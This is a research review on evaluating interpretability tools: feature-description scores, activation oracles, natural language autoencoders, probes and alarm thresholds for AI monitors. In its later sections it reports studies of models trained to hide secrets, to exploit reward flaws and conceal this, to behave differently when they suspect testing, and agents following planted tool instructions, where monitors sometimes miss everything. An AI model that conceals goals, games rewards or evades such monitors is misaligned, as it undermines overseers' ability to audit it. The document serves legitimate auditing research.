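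Descriptions carry information about features, at least on average. Jev's score was higher on the original stored texts, at 0.478, but the ranking of features was similar on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The stored texts may therefore inflate the scores without changing the order of the features much, though the two sets also differ in length and in their share of random text.

Ten windows per feature were too few for finer comparisons. When Chen used Jev to choose the best of each feature's competing descriptions, the two halves of the windows gave different winners for 25–31% of features.

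Another problem is that Bills and colleagues' data mixes strong and random texts, so a simulator can score well by recognising which texts activate a neuron without knowing which tokens do. For 400 of the neurons, Chen predicted activity on every token of the five strongest texts and on no others. This scored 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. The released files list the strongest texts first, but GPT-4 did not see this order and so could not have used it. Chen recommends reporting separately how well a simulator predicts activity within texts. Most of Jev's score of 0.331 on the ordinary web text came from its performance within texts.

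### Whether well-scored descriptions pass direct tests

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of GPT-4's best descriptions, all with scores of at least 0.8. For each one, a language model listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description, and the researchers placed them in sentences. They also searched a large collection of text for other phrases that activated the neuron. This gave two measures:

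- Precision: the share of fitting phrases that activated the neuron, which averaged 64%
- Recall: the share of activating phrases that fit the description, which averaged 50%

One neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. The test is strict in one respect, because it counts any activity above zero.

Huang and colleagues explain how an inaccurate description of a neuron can score highly. Each score came from only ten texts: the five that activated the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts would reveal the mistake. If the test used phrases chosen to fit the description instead, half of them would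 reveal it.

Among the 300 descriptions, the correlation between the score and a combined measure of precision and recall was −0.1. A strong correlation was unlikely because all the scores lay between 0.8 and 1. Still, someone choosing among these high-scoring descriptions would have gained nothing by preferring the highest score.

Even a description with perfect precision and recall would only specify when a neuron is active, not what the neuron does. OpenAI acknowledged this limit when it released the descriptions. A neuron that is active on full stops might cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences.

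Huang and colleagues tested the effects of neurons by swapping their values between prompts. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, giving them the values they had for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers ran such tests for numbers, verbs, places and expressions of time. For each concept, they ranked neurons by how well GPT-4's descriptions of them matched the concept, then swapped the top few per cent, followed by larger groups.

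On most tasks, the neurons chosen using GPT-4's descriptions changed GPT-2 XL's answer about as often as random neurons did, though neurons for numbers did better. Neurons chosen because their activity matched the relevant words did much better on every task, so the layers did contain neurons that affected the answer, but GPT-4's descriptions were a poor way to find them. No single neuron changed the model's behaviour in any test. This suggests that part of the problem is describing neurons one at a time, since GPT-2 XL seems to spread these concepts over hundreds of them. The results may not apply to SAE features or to descriptions by current models.

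Bills and colleagues had proposed another causal test, the ablation score. It replaces the neuron's real activity with the simulator's predictions and measures how much the model's output changes:

1 − (change with simulated activity / change with the neuron fixed at its average)

An ablation score of 1 means replacing the neuron's activity with the simulated activity leaves the output unchanged, and 0 means the description is no more useful than the neuron's average. Because the score is a ratio, it can be high even for a neuron that hardly affects the output. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the OpenAI team mostly used the correlation instead because it takes less computing power, and found it a reasonable substitute.

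*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* applies this test to image models. The paper's own method scored more than three times as high as earlier methods of describing neurons, which did poorly. It also identified several roles for the same neuron, which a description based only on the strongest examples would miss. A high ablation score shows that a description preserves the neuron's contribution to the output, but not what that contribution is.

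### What a calibrated score would need

To turn a score into a probability, researchers would first have to define a yes-or-no event more precise than "the description is right." A usable event might be that, on new web text, at least 80% of the phrases that fit the description activate the feature, and at least 80% of the activating phrases fit the description. The definition would also need to state how much activity counts as activation.

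The wording of descriptions makes this difficult. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of the GPT-4 descriptions. It is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta, or whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. Two careful judges could reach different results for the same description, so the definition of the event also has to specify the judge, whether a person or a particular language model.

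The next step would be to run the full test on a random sample of features and count how many pass at each level of the ordinary score. If 55 of 100 features with detection scores between 0.8 and 0.9 passed, a new feature in that range would have about a 55% chance of passing, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Platt scaling could smooth these frequencies into a curve. The probabilities would apply to features from the same kind of SAE, scored in the same way.

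If a score's intraclass correlation (ICC) across random draws is near zero, almost all the variation in scores comes from the draw rather than from differences between features. Features with high and low scores will then pass about equally often, so calibration would give every feature a probability of passing close to the overall pass rate.

Van der Ben and colleagues measured reliability and Chen looked for shortcuts, but neither study converted scores into probabilities. Huang and colleagues came closer, because their precision is a frequency on new examples. A neuron has about a 64% chance of responding to a random phrase that fits a random description scoring at least 0.8. A calibration curve would also need to show how this figure changes for lower scores, which they did not report.

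*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026) estimated the error in scores that rely on human judges. With three crowd workers and 180 inputs per neuron, at about $2.20 per description, the expected error in the correlation was 20–25%, depending on the prior used to combine the ratings. This range measures error in the score and does not give the probability that the description is correct.

Artificial test cases with known answers could show how likely an automated explanation is to be right. Atkinson and Feucht describe SASC, a method that researchers tested on artificial functions built to respond to known topics. It found the right description for 88% of them, and for about 67% under harder conditions. SASC also produces what its developers call a confidence score, but this measures, in standard deviations, how much more strongly a function responds to text that matches the description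 than to unrelated text. Grouping the artificial cases by score would show how often descriptions with a given score are right. But the artificial functions are probably simpler than real features, so these frequencies might be too high for real features.

Claims about a feature's effects would need to be calibrated separately, against a different event, such as the model's accuracy on a related task falling by at least five percentage points when the feature is deleted. The frequency with which explanations correctly predict activity can't be used instead, because a number of well-described neurons have no more effect than random ones.

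## Testing stated confidence where the answer is known

Nobody can look up what an ordinary model's activations encode, so researchers test a tool's calibration on a model they have trained to hold a known piece of information. They record how often the tool recovers that information and how much confidence it reports each time.

The best-known test of this kind is a game called Taboo, which Anthropic used to test activation oracles, language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Researchers fine-tune a target model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and the oracle has to name the word. Because the word never appears in the target model's text, the oracle can't find it through text inversion, which means reconstructing the text around an activation. Text inversion makes many other tests of oracles hard to interpret.

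*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) uses the game to compare five measures of confidence. It tests four oracles, built on two of Alibaba's Qwen models and two of Google's Gemma models.

### How an oracle receives an activation

The oracle and the target model are copies of the same chat model, each with its own small set of added weights. A single test has four steps:

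1. The target model reads a prompt such as "Hint me". The researchers record its activations at one layer for the last ten positions. Call each of these h.
2. The oracle receives a different prompt, with ten placeholder tokens followed by a question such as "What is the secret word in this text?"
3. At each placeholder, the oracle's own activation r becomes r + s × ‖r‖ × h/‖h‖.
4. The oracle answers in words.

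Here ‖r‖ is the length of the vector r, and s is a strength setting that is normally 1. The oracle therefore receives only the direction of h, rescaled to the length of its own activation to keep the input within the range used in training. It does not receive the target model's text, so without the activations its input would be identical for all 20 secret words and it could be right at most one time in 20. With 100 prompts and three questions for each word, there were 6,000 cases per oracle for every method.

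### Five measures of confidence

- **Answer probability:** The oracle writes its answer, and the confidence is the product of the probabilities it gave to the answer's tokens.
- **Agreement:** The oracle answers the same question 20 times with some randomness. The confidence is the share of samples that give the most common answer.
- **Written number:** After answering, the oracle states its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100.
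- **Label probability:** The researchers offer five labels, from "very low" to "very high", and use the probability that the oracle gives to "very high".
- **Forced choice:** The oracle scores each of the 20 candidate words, and the researchers turn the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The top word is the answer, and its probability is the confidence.

Each cell gives the accuracy, the ECE and the AUROC, with agreement measured at a sampling temperature of 1:

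| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 41%, 0.255, 0.840 | 23%, 0.131, 0.835 | 22%, 0.037, 0.666 | 43%, 0.151, 0.905 |
| Agreement | 40%, 0.057, 0.829 | 23%, 0.147, 0.851 | 22%, 0.177, 0.724 | 43%, 0.134, 0.887 |
| Written number | 41%, 0.582, 0.516 | 23%, 0.753, 0.404 | 22%, 0.783, 0.500 | 43%, 0.562, 0.531 |
| Label probability | 41%, 0.425, 0.812 | 23%, 0.069, 0.778 | 22%, 0.181, 0.635 | 43%, 0.088, 0.813 |
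| Forced choice | 65%, 0.078, 0.940 | 53%, 0.080, 0.936 | 59%, 0.090, 0.922 | 55%, 0.131, 0.959 |

Forced choice ranked answers by confidence more accurately than the other methods on every oracle, and it also got the most answers right. If an auditor kept only the more confident half of its answers, at least 90% of those kept would be correct.

The gain comes from removing competition between wordings. When the oracle answers wrongly in free text, it almost never names one of the 20 words. It writes "secret", "password" or "yes", or nothing at all, and these generic answers take probability away from the real candidates. Forced choice still found the secret word in 32–48% of these cases, so the oracle often has information that its written answer doesn't show.

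Forced choice can identify the secret word only if the list contains it, as it always did in this study. The probabilities add up to 1 over the words the auditor supplies, so if the secret word were missing, a wrong word would still rank first, possibly with high confidence.

The written number is close to useless. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, so its ECE of 0.783 is the gap between 100% and its accuracy. On Qwen3.6-27B, the AUROC of 0.404 means wrong answers tended to get higher numbers than right ones. In one example, the target model was hiding "blue". The oracle wrote 100% for both a correct and an incorrect answer, while the agreement method gave them 75% and 10%. The label method uses the same question but takes the oracle's probabilities instead of its reply. "Very high" is the most likely label in nearly every case, but its probability varies with whether the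 answer is right.

No measure had the lowest ECE on all four oracles. Agreement was best calibrated on Qwen3-8B, answer probability on Gemma-2-9B, and label probability on both 27B models. An auditor with a fifth oracle could not tell from these results which measure to read as a probability. The top and bottom of the AUROC ranking are more dependable. Forced choice came first and the written number last on all four oracles, and this order held in almost every random resampling of the secret words.

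### Why sampling temperature changes calibration

Agreement estimates how likely the oracle is to repeat itself, which need not match how often it is right. The match depends on the sampling temperature T, the setting that controls how random the samples are. For one-token answers, sampling at temperature T makes each answer's chance proportional to p^(1/T), where p is its original probability. Suppose an oracle gives "moon" 60%, "secret" 30% and "snow" 10%. The expected share of "moon" is then:

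- 78% at T = 0.5
- 60% at T = 1
- 47% at T = 2

"Moon" stays the most common answer and is no more or less likely to be the secret, but the stated confidence falls by 31 points. The Gemma-2-9B oracle behaved the same way. As T rose from 0.3 to 1.5, its accuracy hardly changed, from 21.8% to 21.4%, while its ECE fell from 0.613 to 0.054.

Changing the temperature can also alter the ranking of answers, unlike rescaling a finished score with labelled data. On Qwen3.6-27B, raising T from 0.5 to 2 reduced the calibration error (ECE) from 0.327 to 0.077, but ranking quality (AUROC) fell from 0.864 to 0.770 and accuracy from 23% to 17%. Someone who only wants to check the most promising answers first would do better with T = 0.5, despite its worse calibration.

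Torrielli and colleagues choose the temperature using a few secret words that the auditor already knows, picking the value at which the oracle's average agreement on those words equals its accuracy on them. With five such words, the expected calibration error (ECE) on the remaining words was close to the lowest that any temperature gave. On Gemma-3-27B, for example, it was 0.124, compared with 0.135 at the default temperature and 0.117 at the best one.

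Using five labelled words requires a separate fine-tuned target model and 300 graded answers for each word, so the auditor needs five models with known secrets of the same kind as the unknown one. The auditor can take ten samples instead of 20 and keep most of the benefit. On Qwen3-8B, the ECE was 0.240 with three samples, 0.069 with ten and 0.057 with 20.

### An audit with neither candidates nor labels

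An auditor who suspects a hidden objective usually has no list of candidates and no solved examples. Torrielli and colleagues consider this the hardest and most important case. They recommend using agreement at T = 1, where the ECE ranged from 0.057 to 0.177 across the four oracles. They also argue that a good ranking matters more here than a calibrated probability, because the auditor will check answers by hand, starting with the most confident. Answer probability and agreement both rank answers without labels, with AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.91.

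These figures are probably somewhat optimistic for a real audit, because the study used the known answers in two other places. To extract an answer from free text, the researchers took the first of the 20 candidate words that appeared in it, which an auditor without the list could not do. On three of the four oracles, they also chose the layer that gave the highest accuracy. The choice made a large difference on Qwen3.6-27B, where accuracy was 6% with activations from halfway through the model and 41% with activations from three quarters of the way through. An auditor who picked the halfway layer would have had no labels to show that nearly all the answers were wrong.

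Checking by hand is also harder for an objective than for a secret word, which is short and specific, because answers to open questions are often too vague to check. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tried the public Qwen3 oracles on open questions in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*. About half of the free-text answers were too generic to test, and when the researchers pressed for detail, the oracles confidently made up details. The researchers name the lack of calibration training as one of three fixable causes and suggest multiple-choice or yes-or-no formats. The later success of forced choice fits that suggestion.

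*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) argues that some apparent failures come from where the threshold is set. When tested on detecting sycophancy (answers that flatter the user), an oracle tended to answer "No", and its accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing. But the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83. A different threshold would have recovered much of that signal, though setting one requires some labelled cases.

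They also retrained the oracle on questions about the model's own reasoning, written to be hard to answer from the preceding text alone. Together with other changes, this raised a score for avoiding false details from 68.8% to 84.6%, and a score for giving specific answers from 0.076 to 0.205, where 0 is chance level. The researchers warn that the language models that judge open-ended answers are noisy, and that the improved oracle still hallucinates often.

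To remedy this at the time of use, Bauer and colleagues filter the oracle's answers by agreement. On the secret-word task, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they sampled ten answers and kept only cases in which at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right. Only 19.4% of cases passed the filter, so out of 100 cases an auditor would keep about 18 right answers and discard roughly 28 other right ones.

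Such a filter may work less well on open questions. In Taboo, an oracle that keeps answering "secret" is wrong, and the calibration figures count it as wrong. But if the question is why a model changed its answer, an oracle could reply "the model is reconsidering its approach" ten times out of ten, giving perfect agreement on an answer that nobody could show to be false.

### Explanations that identify without describing

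Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the other main kind of verbalizer, write a free-form description of an activation instead of answering a question about it. Their training does not check whether the description is true. It starts with two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word's input vector and writes a short text. The other, the reconstructor, is cut off after the layer the activation came from and predicts the activation from the text.

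The two copies first train on ordinary text summaries. Anthropic's Claude summarizes the text before each activation, and the verbalizer learns to produce similar summaries. The verbalizer then writes several descriptions of each activation and earns a higher reward the closer the reconstructor's output is to the original vector. A penalty for drifting from the verbalizer's initial writing style keeps the descriptions in readable English.

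*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that this reward favours text that identifies an activation, whether or not the text describes it correctly. For example, an explanation might say that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right region. Replacing the second with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the predicted vector.

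Experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed NLAs, provide some support. Removing true claims from an explanation worsened reconstruction more than removing false ones. But removing false claims that were close to the topic worsened it more than removing unrelated false claims, as expected if reconstruction depends on a claim's closeness to the topic rather than its truth. All of these claims were about the input text, so the experiments did not test claims about what the model was doing with that text.

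There is also evidence that the wording of an NLA's description can carry information about the model's internal state. One NLA description said the model was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse", computed how this changed the reconstruction, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. The description had identified a state with a causal role in choosing the rhyme, but showing this required the intervention because the reconstruction score was not enough.

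Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the gap between identifying and describing. He fed competing explanations of an activation to the reconstructor of a public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, and counted how often the original explanation came closer to the real activation than its rival did:

| Rival explanation | Original comes closer |
|---|---|
| The explanation of an activation from another conversation | 320 of 320 comparisons |
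| The same explanation with one claim changed | 60.2% (95% interval 47–73%) |

One rival explanation changed a single word, from "trademark" to "copyright". On average, making a claim false in this way increased the reconstruction error by only 0.06 degrees, while lightly rewording the explanation without changing any of its claims increased it by 1.78 degrees.

The second row comes from 35 conversations and one NLA, and its interval includes 50%, so we can't tell from it whether the reconstructor detects false claims at all. The test also depends on the original explanation being true. If the claim was already false before Denamganaï changed it, the test compared two false claims, and a result near 50% would be unsurprising.

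### How much of an explanation the text supports

A September 2026 study makes that assumption look doubtful. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues had a language model split each explanation into separate claims and compare them with the text that the model under study had read. For the four NLAs that Anthropic released, between 76% and 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text, with the highest figure, 92.6%, for Qwen2.5-7B.

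The same explanations were still informative. When the researchers showed the same language model only the explanation, it answered questions about the source's topic, sentiment and grammar with 79–86% accuracy, and picked the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. One example suggests how an explanation can be informative even when its details are wrong. The source says that Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the explanation gives "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Every name is wrong, but a reader would correctly gather that the text is about somebody's real name. Readers can therefore be much more confident in the broad theme of an NLA explanation than in any of its details.

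Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs for three models. As reconstruction improved, the explanations became more useful but also contained more unsupported claims and writing errors. Reconstruction correlated with a combined index of these defects at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 in the three models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of made-up claims stayed steady during training. Neither result is a reason to trust individual claims more when the reconstruction score is higher.

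Part of the problem may be what the reward leaves out. If all vectors have length 1, the lowest squared error that any reconstructor can expect is:

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all activations that fit the explanation. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. An explanation that says "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but left and right average to zero, so the expected error stays at 2, exactly as it would without an explanation. The verbalizer earns nothing for this correct partial information.

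Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and asks it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the word "horizontal" now helps, and the verbalizer gets credit for it. The results improved on all three models:

| Model | Training | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Questions about the source answered correctly |
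|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Anthropic's release | 92.6% | 79.4% |
| | Retrained, standard method | 83.7% | 79.7% |
| | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Anthropic's release | 83.1% | 84.7% |
| | Retrained, standard method | 77.8% | 84.2% |
| | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Retrained, standard method | 81.3% | 77.5% |
| | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 78.4% |

This is a real reduction with little loss of usefulness, although predictions of whether the model would answer or refuse became slightly worse on Qwen and Apertus. Most claims remain unsupported, and the new reward still doesn't check them against the text. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between the training runs make it hard to attribute the reduction to the reward alone.

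An unsupported claim can also be true. If an NLA correctly named a secret word that the target model was hiding, this test would count the claim as unsupported, because the word appears nowhere in the text. The test is therefore good for measuring how often an NLA invents details about the input, but poor for assessing claims about the hidden knowledge that auditors want to find. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* proposes treating the measured rate as a minimum error rate for claims about the model's own processing. That is a sensible warning, but an NLA could be wrong less often about processing than about text.

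Explanations can be checked against a word deliberately trained into a model. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied the released NLAs to models fine-tuned to hide "moon", "ship" or "snow". The explanations named the secret word at 14–27% of positions in the text, although the NLAs had never been trained on the fine-tuned models. They also compared models with different secrets at positions where the text was identical. The explanations named the model's own word at 12–25% of these positions and another model's word at 2.8% at most.

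Text inversion cannot explain a difference between identical texts. The two rates also show how strong the evidence from a single mention is, since the right word turns up at least four times as often as a wrong one. Repeated mentions within a conversation add less evidence than this ratio suggests, because neighbouring activations are similar and their explanations may repeat the same error.

### From planted words to goals and beliefs

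Auditors care about goals, plans and beliefs that arise without anyone planting them. Before asking whether calibration carries over that far, it is worth asking whether it carries over from one secret word to another. Torrielli and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to agreement on ten of their words and tested it on the other ten:

| Oracle | ECE before | ECE after, on new words | ECE after, on new cases with the same words |
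|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.061 | 0.094 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.145 | 0.012 | 0.027 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.225 | 0.099 | 0.010 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.123 | 0.035 | 0.020 |

The correction made calibration on new words worse for Qwen3-8B. It helped for Gemma-2-9B, but the error was still ten times as large as on familiar words. The words differ greatly in difficulty. At T = 1, the Gemma-2-9B oracle found "jump" 63% of the time and never found "wave" or "song". The table uses only one division of the words, so the exact figures could change. Still, we can learn much less about a new secret from 6,000 cases built from 20 secrets than from 6,000 independent secrets.

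A planted word may also be unusually easy to read, because the fine-tuning consists largely of conversations about that one word and seems to leave a trace in everything the model processes. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the fine-tuned model and had an NLA describe the difference. This revealed the secret for most of the models, and the most informative positions came before the user's message began. A goal that formed gradually over ordinary training might be active only in rare situations. Both this subtraction and the standard way of building an oracle also rely on an earlier copy of the model that has everything except the goal, and no such copy would exist.

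The same NLAs did less well on models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice or similar material. They beat a method that used only the models' outputs, but not the best existing methods for comparing two models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* reports more encouraging evidence from a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and to conceal this. An automated auditor with an NLA found the cause without access to the training data. A verbalizer can therefore help to uncover a planted goal as well as a planted word, but such a success does not show how often confident descriptions of goals are right.

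Beliefs raise a further difficulty because they change from one prompt to the next. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to create a known answer for each prompt. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training made the model much less likely to mention tests in its written reasoning, with mentions falling from 43% of cases to 20% on one set of questions. The symbol then served as a label for a belief that the model often did not state.

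The researchers tested ten linear probes, activation oracles, and the Jacobian lens, which converts an activation into scores for words by approximating the model's later layers. They built all of these on the original model so that none could learn what the symbol meant. None reliably recovered the label. Donnelly and colleagues consider this an easy test because the model relied on obvious cues such as the format of exam questions.

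The label is less certain than a secret word. When the system prompt stated that the conversation was an evaluation, the symbol's frequency on one set of harmful requests rose from 5% to 94%, which suggests that it tracks the belief. But on a set of scenarios in which the model acts as an agent, the symbol appeared in only 0.4% of answers even after the same statement, although the original model had openly suspected a test in 13.5% of these scenarios. A missing symbol may therefore mean that the model had no suspicion or that it failed to mark one, so some of the tools' apparent errors could be errors in the label.

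The planted tests also leave out models that have no secret, which auditors will constantly encounter. Every target model in the calibration study had one. Forced choice has no "none of these" option, and the results don't show how often an oracle would give consistent answers about a secret that does not exist. An 80% confidence that is calibrated for models with secrets would be too high in a group where most models have none.

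Researchers could test more directly whether calibration carries over to new kinds of content by planting several kinds, such as words, facts, goals and beliefs about the situation, in some models and leaving others clean. They could then fit the calibration on all kinds but one and measure the error on the kind they left out. If confidence fitted to words, facts and beliefs stayed calibrated on planted goals, that would be fair evidence that it extends to new kinds of planted content. Its calibration on goals that nobody planted would still depend on how similar their traces are to those of planted content, and researchers could check this only by confirming some of those goals by other means.

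## Probe probabilities and alarm thresholds when conditions change

It is much easier to check whether a model's answer is right than to check what its activations encode, so researchers can calibrate probes for correctness on thousands of labelled cases. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, did this with an 8-billion-parameter language model that forecasts news events. The model reads a question and some articles, reasons in writing, then gives an answer and a probability that the answer is right. The researchers trained a probe on one layer's activations to predict whether the answer would turn out to be right. They also trained probes on two general-purpose GLM models that answered similar questions. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE):

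| Model and questions | Probe | Model's stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting model, familiar sources | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Forecasting model, Sky Sports | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Forecasting model, Al Jazeera | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 |

On familiar sources, forecasts that the model rated 93% likely were right only 70% of the time, and those it rated 75% likely were right 44% of the time. The probe's probabilities stayed close to the real frequencies. But the probe separated right forecasts from wrong ones no better than the model's stated probabilities did, with an AUROC of about 0.76 for both. The probe's advantage came from using labels to learn the right scale. Platt scaling would have adjusted the stated probabilities in the same way and might have closed much of the gap.

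A test on competition mathematics supports the same conclusion. Sarfati and colleagues took a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence and rescaled its stated confidence with isotonic regression. The rescaled confidence had an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143, although the probe ranked answers better than any alternative they tried.

The forecasting probe kept its advantage on both new sources, but its error on Al Jazeera questions was three times its error on familiar questions. It was also larger than the stated probability's error on familiar questions. A probe can therefore remain the best available option even when its probabilities are much less accurate than its published ECE suggests.

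Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found in *Calibrating LLM Judges* that calibration can also depend on how hard the questions are. They studied language models that judge which of two answers is better, and trained linear probes to predict whether the judge's choice was right. With Meta's Llama 70B as the judge, the probe's ECE on a difficult new benchmark was 0.077, compared with 0.145 for the judge's stated confidence. On an easier benchmark, the stated confidence was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.045 compared with 0.067 for the probe. The judges were right more often on the easier questions, so the probe was underconfident, while the judges' typically high stated confidence happened to be closer to their actual accuracy.

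The researchers consider this caution desirable where errors would do serious harm. But a probe trained on easy questions could be overconfident on hard ones for the same reason. Despite low calibration error, the Llama probe also ranked examples poorly on the difficult benchmark, with an AUROC of only 0.58.

All these probabilities concern whether an answer is right, not what the model represents. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) describes a linear probe trained to predict how often a model gets a question right over 50 attempts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 after the researchers grouped the questions. The probe's direction was almost perpendicular to the one that best predicted the model's stated confidence. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model "knows" when it is likely to be wrong but fails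 to express this.

The correlation is good evidence that the activations carry information about accuracy. But the probe might be responding to signs of a difficult question, such as an obscure topic, rather than to the model's assessment of itself, and labels for right and wrong answers are not enough to tell which. The right angle adds little evidence, because unrelated directions in activation space are usually almost perpendicular.

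### Certifying a false-alarm rate

A monitoring system has to turn scores into alarms, which requires a threshold. The threshold does not need calibrated probabilities. It needs a known false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that score above it. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, sets thresholds with a standard statistical method based on ranks:

1. Collect m harmless cases that played no part in training the probe. They must be independent draws from the same population as future harmless cases.
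2. Sort their scores from highest to lowest.
3. Put the threshold at the score with rank r, and raise an alarm only for scores above it.

The true false-alarm rate at this threshold is unknown because it depends on which harmless cases the researcher happened to collect. For continuous scores, the rate follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution, with mean r/(m + 1), however the scores themselves are distributed. Ties can only lower the rate. Gao chooses the largest r that gives at least a 95% probability that the true rate is no higher than the target.

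The strictest choice, r = 1, sets the threshold at the highest score in the sample. The true rate then exceeds 5% only if none of the m cases came from the highest-scoring 5% of the population, which has probability 0.95^m. This probability is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59, so certifying a 5% rate with 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent harmless cases. At the same confidence, a 10% rate requires 29 and a 1% rate requires 299.

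Conformal methods also use ranks but usually give a weaker guarantee. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compare the two kinds. Their conformal rule picks the most sensitive threshold that satisfies:

(false alarms among the m calibration cases + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ target rate

This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the target on average over all the calibration sets that a researcher might have collected. It does not limit how often an individual set gives a threshold that is too low. For a 5% target, the two guarantees compare as follows:

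| | Holds on average | Holds with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest harmless cases needed | 19 | 59 |
| Rank of the threshold among 100 cases | 5th | 2nd |
| Average false-alarm rate with 100 cases | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% | 44% | 4% |

The stronger guarantee usually means missing more harmful cases, because the threshold flags only 2% of harmless ones. More calibration cases allow a threshold closer to the target, which reduces these extra misses.

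Neither guarantee covers how many harmful cases the monitor catches. Schirmer and colleagues tested monitors that look for errors in a language model's solutions to mathematics problems. With a false-alarm target of 30%, monitors that used scores from a separate checking model caught over 90% of the wrong solutions, while those that used the original model's word probabilities caught about half.

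Both guarantees also require future cases to resemble past ones. The conformal guarantee assumes exchangeability, which *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) defines as the cases having the same joint distribution in any order. A new harmless case is then equally likely to take any rank among the old ones, so its chance of ranking above the old case with rank r is at most r/(m + 1). Gao's guarantee further requires independent draws. If the new cases come from a different population, the calculation still yields a threshold, and the calibration data don't reveal the change.

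The threshold is set using only harmless requests, so a change in the share of harmful requests does not affect the false-alarm rate, though it does change how many alarms are genuine. The guarantee on the false-alarm rate no longer holds if the harmless requests change or if the model produces different activations for the same requests.

### Several readings of the same task

An agent that carries out a long task may give a monitor dozens of chances to raise a false alarm. If each reading has a 5% false-alarm rate and the readings are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten readings is:

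1 − 0.95^10 = 40%

If each reading has a 5% chance of raising an alarm and the readings are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in 20 readings is 64%. Readings from the same task are rarely independent, and Gao shows that the rate over ten readings could be anything from 5%, if the alarms always coincide, to 50%, if they never do. Even an accurate measurement of the rate per reading therefore doesn't determine the rate per task.

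The solution is to calibrate on whole tasks. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes this for probes that predict when a robot-controlling model will fail. For each successful episode in the calibration set, the method records only the highest score at any step, then sets the threshold from these maxima. A new successful episode's maximum is equally likely to take any rank among them, so the false-alarm guarantee covers the entire episode, regardless of how the steps are correlated.

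This means each task counts as one case, however many readings it contains. Six tasks with ten readings each provide 60 scores but only six independent maxima, far fewer than the 59 needed to certify a 5% rate.

### High AUROC and no detections

Gao used this method to test activation monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents use tools and some tool results contain planted instructions. The monitors read the agent's activations after such a result and predict whether the agent will carry out the planted instruction. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, attempted each case up to ten times. Gao counted a case as a detection if any of its unsafe attempts set off the alarm, and as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts did. A case with both kinds of attempt is therefore included in both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

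One monitor averaged the activations over the whole request and had an AUROC of 0.922. At its 5% setting, it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt.

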